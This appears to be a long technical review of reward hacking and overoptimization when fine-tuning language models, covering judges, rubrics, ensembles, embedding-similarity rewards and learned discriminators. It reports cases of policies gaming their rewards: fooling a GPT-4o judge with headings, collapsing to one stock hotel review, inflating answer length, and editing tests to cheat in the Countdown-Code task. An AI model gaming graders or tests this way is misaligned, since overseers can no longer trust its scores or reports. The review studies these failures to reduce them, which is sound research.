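To test the shape, the researchers used a 70B gold model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them into as many as 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-N reached on 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192. The formula a + b√(log M) explained 97 to 99% of the variation in these peaks. When a third of the labels differed from the gold model's ranking, it explained about 95 to 96%.

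The evidence for slow growth is strong, since formulas with √M or M fitted much worse (80% and 57% for the smallest proxy). The evidence for the square root is weaker, because plain log M fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy (99.0%, compared with 99.2%) and slightly better with noisy labels. The experiment used no reinforcement learning. Its only alternative to best-of-N was reweighting answers the starting policy had already written.

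### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

Developers use a KL penalty on the assumption that a policy close to its starting point can't do much damage. Kwa and colleagues prove that this assumption fails if the proxy reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme errors falls more slowly than under any exponential distribution.

Suppose the chance that an output from the starting policy has an error above x is 1/x³. A new policy could behave the same way, except that with probability 10/x it produces an output with an error above x. This raises its average proxy reward by about 10 points or more. For x = 1,000, it does this 1% of the time and diverges from the starting policy by only about 0.15 nats. For x = 1,000,000, the divergence is about 0.0003 nats. The proxy reward rises even though nearly all outputs stay the same. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic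 Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

With normally distributed errors, the same method at x = 1,000 would take about 5,000 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes expected quality grow without limit.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found mostly light tails, though one test was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model overrated. Producing the best one 1% of the time would have required 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it can't rule out more extreme errors. But heavy tails probably didn't cause the decline in Gao and colleagues'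 experiments. Kwa and colleagues suspect a dependence between error and quality, as in their example with mediocre outputs.

A reward with a maximum avoids catastrophic Goodhart. Negated distance already has a maximum, and a developer can give a reward model one by squashing its score into a fixed range. But a maximum doesn't prevent ordinary exploits. Robometer's estimated probability of success could not exceed 1, yet the robot trained with it still learned to open the wrong drawer.

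### What ensembles fix and what they leave

If errors differ from one reward model to the next, a developer can train several and distrust outputs on which they disagree. Suppose five models score one answer at 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 5.0, and all score another at 1.5. The first answer has the higher average, 1.82, but the second ranks higher if the developer uses the lowest score (1.5 against 0.8) or subtracts half the variance from the average (1.5 against 0.55).

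In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested all three rules with a 7B gold model and ensembles of five proxies that differed only in their random seeds. Under best-of-N with N up to 12,500, the gold reward never declined with the minimum or the variance penalty, but it did decline with the plain average when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Reinforcement learning still slightly overoptimized the minimum and the variance penalty, but a small KL penalty of 0.01 stopped this without reducing the final quality. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the final quality.

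Experiments with human preference data were less encouraging. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) compared reward model ensembles whose members shared a pretrained model with ensembles whose members were pretrained separately. Separate pretraining made the errors more varied and the results better. When each method picked the best of several summaries, a larger reward model scored the pick above the starting policy's summary 90% of the time with separate pretraining, 87.3% with shared pretraining and 85.3% with a single reward model.

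Combining reward models into ensembles did not remove errors that all the members shared. Policies trained to be helpful wrote about half of their answers as lists, though only about 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists. Summaries optimized against one ensemble doubled in length. Those optimized against another, trained to detect factual errors, became shorter and left out numbers, which made false statements easier to avoid. Far from the training data, all the models extrapolated in the same direction, so disagreement among them did not reveal the errors.

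Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove the corresponding result for averages. As an ensemble grows, the gold reward of the policy trained on it approaches that of a policy trained on the average of all possible members, and the gap shrinks like 1/√n for n members. Adding members averages out their independent mistakes but does not remove a bias they share.

### Rubrics that omit what to avoid

Many developers now replace the single judgement with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for each prompt. A language model called the verifier decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is roughly those criteria's share of the total weight. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong verifier. They used three frontier models as the gold standard.

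The researchers measured exploitation as the share of the policy's newly credited criteria that all three gold models rejected.

| | Weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) | Strong verifier (GPT-OSS-120B) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly credited before training, medical | 10.3% | 4.8% |
| Wrongly credited before training, science | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| New credits rejected, medical | 39% → 65% | 15–21%, no trend |
| New credits rejected, science | 63% → 75% | 19–28%, no trend |

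The weak verifier often gave full credit when an answer met half of a two-part criterion, or mentioned the right topic without making the required claim. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with this verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The training reward kept rising, so it could not be used to decide when to stop training.

The strong verifier mostly fixed this problem but exposed another. On medical questions, frontier models given the rubric preferred the trained policy's answers to the starting model's on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric they preferred the starting model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. It is easy to list the facts an answer should mention but hard to list every way it could mislead. About 90%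 of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including specified content, and less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content.

Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once and used a set of language models as their gold standard. They did not test whether rubrics with more penalties would solve the problem.

### A judge that rewarded formatting

A judge can fail even when it is given the correct answer. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a run in which GPT-4o compared a 4B model's answers to trivia questions with reference answers. At around step 400, the share of answers GPT-4o marked correct on SimpleQA, a benchmark not used in training, jumped from about 5% to about 95%.

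The model had not learned the answers. On a fixed sample of 150 questions at the end of training, the judge marked 31.3% of the responses correct, but only 6.7% of all responses contained the reference answer, slightly fewer than before training. Of the responses marked correct, 85% lacked the reference answer. Su does not explain why the judge passed 31.3% of responses in this sample but about 95% on the training curve. Both rates are far above the share of answers that were right.

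The formatting had changed, and the responses now had headings, bullet points and sections labelled "Key context". When Su had GPT-4o reformat other models' answers in a similar way without changing their content, the share marked correct rose by 7 to 13 percentage points. A simple search for the reference answer exposed the error. Repeated grading would not have exposed it, because grading the exploited responses five times gave almost the same result each time.

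Only one of 16 runs in the project failed like this. Su then replaced the long grading prompt with a five-line one and has not seen the problem since, though a failure this rare is hard to rule out. Whether a policy finds an exploit seems to depend partly on how easy the exploit is to discover by chance. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic graders, describes an experiment with eight biases planted in judges. Policies exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 training steps, and never found the other two.

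In another case from the review, policies trained against judges that reasoned before grading learned to write answers that the gold judge also overrated. These policies won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark. A rising gold score is good evidence of quality only if the gold judge doesn't share the proxy's weaknesses.

### Missing curves for similarity scores

A literature search found no experiment that tracks a gold reward in this way while a policy optimizes a similarity score. In the nearest equivalent, Stiennon and colleagues found that quality peaked early when they selected summaries by ROUGE.

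Wang and colleagues trained a model on similarity to human critiques, but they give no curve of quality against optimization. When the reward was recall, the model wrote far too many critiques, and its benchmark results fell as the training reward rose. The F1 reward worked for longer, but late in training the model began to repeat the same critique. This raised the similarity reward while the model's judgements of which answer was better became less accurate. The language model that computed the similarity probably counted each repetition as another match, so the researchers changed its prompt to have it check for repeated arguments first.

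## Fine-tuning a language model to match the embeddings of reference texts

When Wang and colleagues rewarded similarity to human critiques, their model learned to repeat itself within an answer. A policy rewarded for similarity can also give the same answer every time, choosing the one that resembles the most references. Jelassi and colleagues published energy-based fine-tuning (EBFT) in March 2026, and its reward counters this. EBFT applies feature matching, the method Abbeel and Ng used to imitate drivers, to text embeddings.

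### Estimating the loss from one reference

Let c be a context, such as a prompt or the first part of a document. Let y be a reference continuation, ŷ a continuation by the policy, and φ the feature map. The feature-matching loss is

L = average over c of ‖E[φ(ŷ)] − E[φ(y)]‖²

The first average inside the bars is over the policy's continuations of c, and the second is over all the continuations that people would write. Most datasets contain only one reference per context, so the second average is unknown. EBFT replaces it with the features of that reference.

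Suppose people answer a question with A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. With one-hot features, A is (1, 0) and B is (0, 1), so the references average (0.7, 0.3). A policy with the same mix has a true loss of zero. Its loss against a single reference is 0.18 if the reference is A and 0.98 if it is B, or 0.42 on average. A policy that always answers A has a true loss of 0.18. Its loss against a single reference is 0 if the reference is A and 2 if it is B, or 0.60 on average.

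Both estimates are too high by 0.42, which is the variance of the references' features. This variance doesn't depend on the policy, so it doesn't change which policy is best or which direction training should move. One reference per context is therefore enough, provided there are many contexts. But the estimated loss has an unknown minimum above zero, so you can't tell from its value alone how close a policy is to a perfect match.

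### A reward with two parts

Let μ be the policy's average features for a context. Expanding the square gives

‖μ − φ(y)‖² = ‖μ‖² − 2μ · φ(y) + ‖φ(y)‖²

Making an output ŷ slightly more probable moves μ in the direction of φ(ŷ). Apart from an adjustment that is the same for every output, this changes the loss in proportion to 2φ(ŷ) · (μ − φ(y)). The reward is the negative of that change:

r(ŷ) = 2φ(ŷ) · φ(y) − 2φ(ŷ) · μ

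The first part measures similarity to the reference, and the second subtracts similarity to the policy's usual outputs. EBFT estimates μ by sampling several outputs for each context and comparing each one with the average of the others.

In the example, similarity to the reference alone gives A an average reward of 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 and B an average of 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. These rewards stay the same whatever the policy does, so training makes A more common until the policy never answers B. Adding the second part makes the rewards depend on how often the policy already gives each answer.

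| Policy's share of A | Reward for A | Reward for B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| 70% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | −0.4 | 0.4 |

Training therefore settles at 70%, where neither answer has an advantage.

A policy can be close to the exemplars without matching their distribution. If each answer is compared separately with a randomly chosen reference, the policy that always answers A has an average squared distance of 0.60, while the policy with the correct mix has 0.84, even though the first policy never gives an answer that people choose 30% of the time. The correct mix does better only when the average embedding of the policy's answers is compared with the average embedding of the references.

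The reward is a weighted sum of features, where each weight is the current gap between the reference and the policy on that feature. Jain and colleagues used the same kind of reward for simulated robots. The feature network is frozen, but the reward changes as the policy does, so a text that gets a high reward will get a lower one once the policy produces it often.

Jelassi and colleagues also tried reducing the second part. Halving its weight would move the balance in the example from 70% to 90%. In their experiments, removing or halving it made the model worse at predicting held-out reference text during training, and benchmark results were slightly lower. They describe the feature-matching loss inconsistently, once as falling faster than with the full reward and once as rising when they removed the second part entirely. Adding some of the usual SFT loss stabilized training. That loss also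 works against collapse because it heavily penalizes a policy for giving B almost no probability.

The "energy" in the method's name comes from a version with a KL penalty, which the experiments didn't use. The best policy in that version multiplies the starting policy's probabilities by the exponential of a weighted sum of features, and physicists call the negative of such a sum an energy. The maximum-entropy model of taxi routes weighted paths by the same kind of exponential.

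### The frozen network, whitening and short rollouts

EBFT embeds a text by running it through a frozen copy of the starting model. It takes the last token's activation vectors at 25%, 50% and 75% of the model's depth, scales each vector to length 1 and concatenates the three. Jelassi and colleagues chose these depths because early layers represent low-level details, middle layers represent meaning and structure, and the final layers specialize in predicting the next token.

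Some directions in this feature space vary much more than others and could dominate the loss. Whitening uses the policy's own samples to estimate how much each direction varies, then rescales the features so that all directions vary about equally. If the policy is already close to the data, the whitened loss approximates the KL divergence that SFT minimizes, but for whole continuations instead of single tokens.

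With only four samples per context and thousands of features, whitening turns the second part of the reward into a penalty for duplicates. Jelassi and colleagues prove that different samples have a similarity of exactly zero after whitening, as long as no sample's features are a weighted sum of the others'. The penalty is 0 for a unique sample, 1.33 if two of the four are identical and 2 if all four are. The first part of the reward becomes twice the cosine between the whitened features of the sample and the reference, so it can't exceed 2.

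This penalty can work for very short texts, where identical samples are common. For long answers, four samples would almost never be identical, so the penalty would almost always be zero, and even two paraphrases would count as completely different. The whitened reward no longer follows the exact gradient of a fixed loss, as the researchers acknowledge, so the 70% result strictly applies only to the version without whitening.

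The rollouts are only eight tokens long for code and four for translation. For code, the policy starts a new rollout at every eighth token of a reference text, so a text of 1,024 tokens provides up to 127 starting points. A modified attention mask lets the model generate all these continuations in parallel. Each one starts from reference text, so the policy has to continue from its own mistakes for only a few tokens. The trained policy still matched the references' features better than SFT did on much longer continuations.

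### Results on code and translation

Jelassi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 100,000 programming questions with reference solutions, and separately on 40,000 samples of raw Python code. They also trained Llama-3.2-1B on 100,000 translated sentence pairs. They compared EBFT with SFT and with reinforcement learning on a verifiable reward. For the programming questions, the reward was 1 if a program passed all its unit tests. Raw code has no such tests. For translation, the reward was BLEU, so EBFT and reinforcement learning each used a measure of similarity to a reference.

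In the table, accuracy is the average share of problems solved across several coding benchmarks. COMET is a learned metric that predicts human ratings of translations. Cross-entropy is the SFT loss per token on held-out references. Lower is better for both losses.

| | Starting model | SFT | Unit tests or BLEU | EBFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Coding questions** | | | | |
| Solved in one attempt | 48.4% | 48.3% | 53.5% | 54.8% |
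| Solved in at least one of 16 | 71.5% | 72.8% | 75.2% | 77.1% |
| Cross-entropy | 0.338 | 0.289 | 0.774 | 0.207 |
| Feature-matching loss | 0.361 | 0.315 | 0.442 | 0.258 |
| **Raw code** | | | | |
| Solved in one attempt | 47.3% | 50.4% | – | 54.8% |
| Cross-entropy | 0.631 | 0.501 | – | 0.499 |
| Feature-matching loss | 0.369 | 0.321 | – | 0.320 |
| **Translation** | | | | |
| COMET | 0.644 | 0.717 | 0.697 | 0.725 |
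| Cross-entropy | 1.870 | 1.782 | 2.454 | 1.670 |
| Feature-matching loss | 0.637 | 0.690 | 0.641 | 0.578 |

On some measures, the model trained with EBFT solved slightly more coding questions than the one trained on unit tests, although EBFT's reward contained no information about whether a program worked. But when the researchers ran SFT first and sampled one answer at random, the model trained on unit tests solved 52.9% of the questions and the EBFT model solved 50.8%. EBFT's advantage over SFT was larger and more consistent. On programming languages absent from the training data, SFT reduced accuracy from 50.6% to 46.5%, while EBFT raised it to 52.4%.

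The models' cross-entropies on coding questions differ greatly. They correspond to a typical probability per reference token of 71% for the starting model, 75% for SFT, 81% for EBFT and 46% for training on unit tests. But the reinforcement-learning runs had no KL penalty to limit their drift from the starting model.

EBFT surprisingly reached a lower cross-entropy than SFT, which minimizes cross-entropy directly. Some EBFT runs included a small amount of the SFT loss, but even without it, cross-entropy on coding questions fell to about 0.25. The researchers attribute this to the link between whitened feature matching and KL divergence. That link explains why cross-entropy falls along with the feature-matching loss, but not why it falls further than under SFT. Part of the reason may be that EBFT, judging by the batch sizes, made at least four times as many updates as SFT per pass through the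 coding questions.

The comparison also favours EBFT in other ways. The table gives each method's best results, and the researchers tried nine combinations of EBFT's main settings but about four for SFT and two for reinforcement learning. EBFT also used much more compute than SFT. One pass through the coding questions took about 36 hours, compared with half an hour for SFT on a single GPU and 28 hours for reinforcement learning on two GPUs.

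A lower feature-matching loss doesn't fully account for the better results. On raw code, EBFT and SFT ended with almost the same feature-matching loss and cross-entropy, but EBFT solved 4.4 percentage points more problems. On translation, SFT greatly improved the COMET score while increasing the feature-matching loss. The loss therefore doesn't reliably predict quality, even if training on it is useful.

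### Can a policy fool the features?

Jelassi and colleagues write that the loss "cannot be fooled" by a model that matches some statistics of the reference texts but differs in others, provided the features are expressive enough that any two distributions with the same average features are identical. They hypothesize that their features come close to meeting this condition, but they don't prove or test this.

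No fixed feature list of this size can satisfy the condition for every possible distribution. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁴⁰ possible eight-token continuations, and a few thousand averages cannot determine that many probabilities.

For example, suppose each answer is a compass direction and its features are an arrow of length 1 pointing that way. If people answer north half of the time and south the other half, the arrows average to zero. A policy that answers east and west equally often has the same average, so the loss is zero even though the policy never gives an answer that a person would. Every answer also earns a reward of zero, so training doesn't change the policy.

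This failure cannot happen if there is only one correct answer, because arrows of length 1 can average to a length-1 arrow pointing north only if they all point north. Adding the SFT loss would also penalize the east-west policy, because that policy gives the real answers no probability. A language model may never reach such an odd distribution in practice, but that depends on the model and the training, and the guarantee does not rule it out. As with Abbeel and Ng's drivers, the training target does not penalize differences that the average features miss.

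The paper does not directly test whether the fine-tuned model exploits the frozen network. A test could search for wrong answers whose features resemble the reference's, or continue training to see whether the loss and benchmark results diverge. The closest evidence comes from experiments that changed the feature network. Replacing its trained weights with random ones reduced performance only modestly, and using a larger, 7-billion-parameter network made little difference. Removing whitening, or averaging features over all tokens instead of using the last token's, reduced performance the most.

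The result with random weights suggests that much of the benefit comes from distinguishing texts rather than representing their meaning. A network with random weights can do this by giving similar features only to similar strings. This would make some exploits harder, but it would also make the reward worse at identifying good paraphrases.

Unit-test accuracy is a gold-standard measure separate from the embeddings. In the raw-code experiment, it levelled off but did not collapse as both losses continued to fall. The researchers attribute the plateau to differences between the training data and the benchmarks. The policy also had little opportunity to exploit the training target, because each rollout had the same number of tokens as the reference passage. It couldn't improve its score by writing longer answers, as policies trained on reward models have done.

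Translations can't be checked with unit tests the way code can. The researchers present one EBFT translation of "What a way for spring training to end" as clean and on-task, but it begins "Quel bonheur", French for "What happiness". The English could describe a happy or an unhappy ending. In another example, EBFT kept the negation in "no more available rooms", which the BLEU-trained model dropped. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common either kind of error is.

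### Using embedding distance as the whole reward

Other methods reward similarity without subtracting the policy's similarity to its own samples. *Embedding distance as a reward signal can replace verifiers for LLM reasoning* (Benechehab, El Hili and colleagues, ICLR 2026 workshop) presents a reward based on the weighted distance between the embeddings of a generated answer and a reference answer. On a reasoning task, training with this reward matched reinforcement learning with the true rewards. This result doesn't show that the subtraction is unnecessary for open-ended writing, because collapsing to one answer does no harm when only one answer is correct.

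*From Data to Rewards* (Benechehab, Singer and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by an overlapping team, explains how to choose the weights in a simple case. It assumes that answers are normally distributed and adds an entropy bonus, which rewards varied output. For a single number with standard deviation σ, the reward is −u(ŷ − y)². If the entropy bonus has strength λ, the best weight is u = λ/(2σ²), so the penalty should be smaller when the data are noisier.

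Suppose the reference answers average 10 with a standard deviation of 2. With λ = 1 and the best weight, 1/8, the policy learns the same average and spread. Doubling the weight reduces the policy's standard deviation to 1.4, and removing the entropy bonus makes it answer 10 every time. An entropy bonus can therefore replace EBFT's second part, but only if its strength is tuned to the spread of the data.

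A single entropy bonus strength may not suit every prompt. In the example with answers A and B, similarity plus an entropy bonus of strength 0.94 gives the correct 70%. For another question that people answer 90% to 10%, the same bonus gives 84% instead of 90%. EBFT's unwhitened reward adapts to both questions because it compares the policy with the references separately for each one.

Several other methods reward cosine similarity to one reference. *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)* (2025) takes the reference from a stronger language model and has an adjustable setting that favours very similar outputs. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* gives no reward below the similarity that initial fine-tuning achieved, so that training doesn't amplify differences between poor answers.

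Cosines can be hard to interpret because unrelated texts of the same type often have similar embeddings. *Shaping Explanations* (2025) therefore subtracts a baseline calculated from the average embedding of randomly chosen explanations and multiplies the result by four. If the baseline is 0.75, cosines of 0.80 and 0.90 become rewards of 0.2 and 0.6. The baseline comes from the dataset, so unlike EBFT's second part, it doesn't penalize the policy for repeating itself.

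A reference can also provide a reward without embeddings. In *RLPR*, Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025) have the policy reason about a question and answer it. They then replace its answer with the reference answer and measure the average probability the policy assigns to the reference's tokens. They subtract the probability it assigns without the reasoning, so the reward measures how much the reasoning helped. On Qwen2.5-7B, this gave an average of 53.6 across seven reasoning benchmarks, compared with 52.6 for rule-based checking. Because the reward depends on the policy's own probabilities, it can change even if the text stays the same.

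### Reports of gaming

A non-exhaustive literature search found no report of a language model gaming a reward based only on the distance between text embeddings. This is weak evidence of safety, because few experiments have looked for such failures. In robotics, a policy rewarded for similarity between an image and an instruction learned to stack the wrong cube.

The closest evidence for text comes from machine translation. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) trained translation models on six metrics in turn. One was BERTScore, which matches the embeddings of words in a translation with those in the reference and isn't trained on human ratings. Another was BLEURT, a neural network trained to predict a quality score from the same two texts. The table shows how the English-to-German scores changed from the start of this training to the point where the chosen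 metric peaked.

| Metric used for training | Its own score | BLEU | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | +4.6% |
| BLEURT | +15.0% | −100% | −435% |

The model trained on BLEURT learned to write a German hotel review regardless of the input. Two almost identical versions of the review made up 1,075 of its 3,003 test translations. BLEURT gave the review 0.87 when the reference was "123" and 0.83 when it was "May the sunshine always be with you." A score that takes a reference as input therefore does not always behave like a distance to that reference.

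Yan and colleagues found many hotel reviews in the translation training data, which made them easy for the model to produce. They suspect that BLEURT's own training data had a similar bias. BERTScore was probably harder to exploit because a stock review can't match the words of every reference. But BERTScore improved little and peaked after only 100 training steps, compared with 5,750 for BLEURT. Its stability at that peak is therefore little evidence of how it would behave under heavier optimization.

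Mixing the BLEURT reward with the usual SFT loss stopped the collapse, as did combining BLEURT with BERTScore. With BERTScore added, the model's translations were again as varied as the references, and COMET scores improved.

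## Rewards learned by telling demonstrations from model output

Training on BLEURT collapsed because the metric kept giving the same hotel review a high score. A discriminator refitted during training could have learned to recognize the review as model output, since human translators don't keep repeating one review. GAIL used such a discriminator to imitate movement, and several groups have now applied the idea to language models. Wiliński and colleagues kept their discriminator simple enough to inspect, so they could trace a training failure to a single feature.

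### How PARED computes its reward

Their method, PARED, describes each answer by eight numbers:

- Helpfulness and harmlessness, which Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, scores from 1 to 10.
- The shares of five topics, which a statistical model estimates from the words in the answer.
- Length in tokens, divided by 2,048.

Two of the eight features are therefore learned scores themselves. The discriminator is a logistic regression:

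D = σ(w · z + b)

Here z contains the eight features, their squares and their 28 pairwise products, 44 numbers in all. Fitting adjusts the weights w and the constant b so that D is close to 1 for demonstrations and close to 0 for the policy's answers. The reward is log D.

Once the policy's averages of all 44 numbers equal the demonstrations' averages, this classifier can do no better than guessing. PARED is a form of feature matching, like Abbeel and Ng's method for copying drivers, but the squares and products also capture how much the features vary and how they vary together. An answer with a wrong date gets the same reward as one with the right date, unless Gemma gives it a lower helpfulness score.

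The policy generates four answers to each prompt and learns from their rewards using GRPO with a KL penalty. After a short warm-up, PARED refits the discriminator before scoring each new batch. In each refit, half the weight goes to the initial data and half to the policy's answers from the last 30 steps and the matching demonstrations.

The main experiment used 4,000 demonstrations by GPT-5.1, which answered each of 2,000 prompts once for an adult and once for a child. Each audience had its own discriminator, but a single policy, based on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, answered both. Gemini 2.5 Flash then compared the trained policy's answers with the original model's on 400 new prompts per audience. It judged every pair in both orders, and the win rates exclude pairs on which its two verdicts disagreed.

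### Win rates on Qwen and Gemma

The experiments compared PARED with SFT and two other methods. One was DPO, which treated each demonstration as better than an answer by the policy. The other used reinforcement learning without a discriminator to maximize the average of Gemma's helpfulness and harmlessness scores. The table gives win rates against the original model.

| Method | Qwen, from the original model | Qwen, after SFT | Gemma 3 4B, from the original model | Gemma 3 4B, after SFT |
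|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT alone | 79.0% | – | 50.1% | – |
| DPO | 46.9% | 82.0% | 47.1% | 54.2% |
| Evaluator scores | 72.4% | 73.8% | 68.4% | 75.9% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 85.8% | 51.7% | 61.8% |

On Qwen, PARED raised the SFT policy's win rate from 79.0% to 85.8%. Its lead over DPO is uncertain because the 95% confidence intervals overlap (83.0–88.2% for PARED and 78.9–84.7% for DPO). Maximizing the evaluator scores directly made the SFT policy worse, although PARED uses the same two scores. A likely reason is that PARED learns what level of each score is typical of the demonstrations. If the demonstrations average 8 for harmlessness, a refitted discriminator gives little extra reward for a 10 once the policy also averages 8. The direct reward is still higher for a 10, even if the answer becomes too cautious.

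On Gemma, the order reversed, and direct maximization beat PARED by 14 points after SFT. Resembling the demonstrations may have been less useful for Gemma, since it performed the same after SFT on them as before. When PARED started from the original model, it also reduced the distance between Gemma's features and those of the demonstrations by only 10%, compared with 69% for Qwen.

PARED also raised the win rate on Qwen after SFT without matching the demonstrations more closely. By the same measure, the distance to them tripled during that run, from 0.0075 to 0.0236. The policy may have improved on the features that influenced the judge while moving further from the demonstrations on others, including length. With only 500 demonstrations, PARED still raised the SFT policy's win rate from 57.9% to 65.5%.

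These figures come from one judge, which may favour certain styles, and the confidence intervals don't include the variation between training runs.

### The length exploit

Wiliński and colleagues repeated the Qwen experiment with a discriminator that they fitted once and then froze, starting the policy from the SFT model. The discriminator for adults had a weight of +2.57 on length and +2.75 on its square. During training, the policy's average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens. Ignoring the products of length with other features, this growth adds about 2.4 to w · z, which multiplies the odds that the discriminator assigns to "demonstration" by about ten.

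The demonstrations averaged only 532 tokens, so the policy was moving away from them. The researchers tracked the classifier's AUC, which is the probability that it scores a random demonstration above a random answer by the policy. An AUC of 0.5 means the classifier separates them no better than chance. By the end of the frozen run, the AUC was 0.076, so the policy's answer outscored the demonstration about 92% of the time.

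When the researchers refitted the discriminator, answer length stayed near 648 tokens and AUC near 0.54. Long answers were now common among the policy's samples, so length no longer indicated a demonstration. The policy trained with the refitted discriminator won 84.2% of direct comparisons with the policy trained with the frozen one.

They also ran both schedules without the length feature. The table gives win rates against the original Qwen model.

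| Features | Start | Frozen discriminator | Refitted discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| With length | Original model | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| With length | SFT | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Without length | Original model | 83.2% | 84.6% |
| Without length | SFT | 83.7% | 84.6% |

The collapse required a frozen reward, a feature that the policy could easily increase, and a fit that gave this feature a positive weight at every length. A learned scalar reward was not enough by itself, because every run used log D from the same type of classifier and not all of them collapsed. Freezing the reward was not enough either, because the frozen reward worked almost as well as the refitted one when length was absent. A negative weight on the square of length would have made the reward peak at a particular length, as a distance does. The starting point also mattered, since the frozen run from the original model did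 not lead to the same growth in length.

The reward's maximum of zero did not prevent the exploit, just as a maximum of 1 had not with Robometer.

Removing the length feature seems to have helped even with refitting when training started from the original model (84.6% against 72.1%). But the researchers judged the runs with and without length in separate batches, so that comparison is less reliable than the one between schedules. Removing the feature also prevents the reward from penalizing answers of the wrong length. Refitting suppressed the exploit while keeping the feature. In Atari, too, persistent reward hacking appeared only with frozen reward models.

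### RARO: comparing an answer with the expert's

Eight features can't show whether a proof is valid or a poem is any good. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, replaced the small classifier with a language model that reasons before it decides. In their method, RARO, one model plays two roles:

1. As the policy, it reasons about a question and writes an answer.
2. As the critic, it reads the question, the expert's answer and the policy's answer, without being told which is which. After reasoning, it picks the expert's answer or declares a tie.
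3. The critic earns 1 for picking correctly and about 0.55 for a tie. The policy earns 1 if the critic picks the policy's answer and 0.6 for a tie.
4. GRPO updates the shared model on both roles at once. Half of the critic's practice pairs come from earlier in training.

With these rewards, a critic that is 80% sure which answer is the expert's does best to choose it, and one that is only 52% sure does best to declare a tie. When the policy's answers have become hard to distinguish from the expert's, ties give the policy a steady reward, whereas forced guesses would reward it at random.

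The table compares RARO with the starting model, SFT and reinforcement learning on a verifiable reward. In Countdown, the policy has to combine four numbers to make 24. DeepMath is a broad set of mathematics problems. The poetry score is the share of comparisons in which GPT-5 preferred the policy's poem to a human poem.

| Task | Policy size | Start | SFT | RARO | Verifiable reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
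| Countdown | 1.5B | 2.0% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath | 7B | 44.2% | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry | 7B | 1.2% | 5.9% | 25.0% | – |

The critic's task is easier in mathematics than in poetry. The DeepMath demonstrations are the known final answers, so the critic can often judge whether the policy is right by comparing two short expressions. This comes close to a verifiable reward, which may explain part of RARO's success on problems that the critic could not solve alone. Poems have no short final answer to compare, but RARO still won about four times as often as SFT on poetry.

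Cai and colleagues also used the trained critic to run knockout tournaments between the policy's answers. With 16 answers per problem, accuracy on DeepMath rose to 68.4%.

Removing parts of the method from the 1.5B DeepMath run shows where the instability comes from. The full method solved 41.3% of problems. Without the stored pairs from earlier in training, accuracy fell to 35.4%. The policy apparently cycled through tricks that the critic no longer detected, and the critic eventually labeled every comparison a tie. The critic also did this when it was trained without reasoning, and accuracy was 35.9%. A critic that saw one answer at a time gave much noisier rewards, and accuracy was 36.9%. Even the full method was unstable on poetry, where the rewards of the policy and the critic oscillated and poem quality rose and fell with them.

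### VARL: a discriminator behind a verifiable reward

If a verifiable reward exists, the discriminator can concentrate on what it misses. A program that passes its tests may still be a poor repair if it replaces the whole file. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, multiply the two signals in a method called VARL:

reward = (1 if the output passes the check, otherwise 0) × D

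D is the discriminator's estimate of how likely it is that the output came from a demonstration rather than the policy. A wrong answer gets no reward even if it looks human-written, and a right answer gets a larger reward if it resembles the demonstrations. The discriminator is a copy of the starting language model with an added classification layer, and it continues to train alongside the policy.

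In a bug-fixing task with 22,000 human repairs, VARL raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 50% to 65%. A model trained on the tests alone was about as accurate, but it rewrote programs from scratch despite instructions in the prompt not to. The VARL model's edits were close in size to human ones.

In story writing, the check was a language model's preference between the policy's story and a human one, so it was also a learned judgement. VARL raised the policy's win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%. A policy trained on the judge alone won slightly more often, but over half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with about 10% of human stories. Repeating one tone makes a policy's stories easy to tell from human ones, so a refitted discriminator lowers the reward for it.

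In the third task, Countdown-Code, the policy has to write an arithmetic expression in one file and can cheat by editing the test in another. OpenAI's o4-mini produced the demonstrations and cheated in 10% of them by changing the test. Training on the test result after SFT led to cheating in more than 96% of outputs at all three strengths of KL penalty. With VARL, the policy cheated in 1% of outputs, and its true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%.

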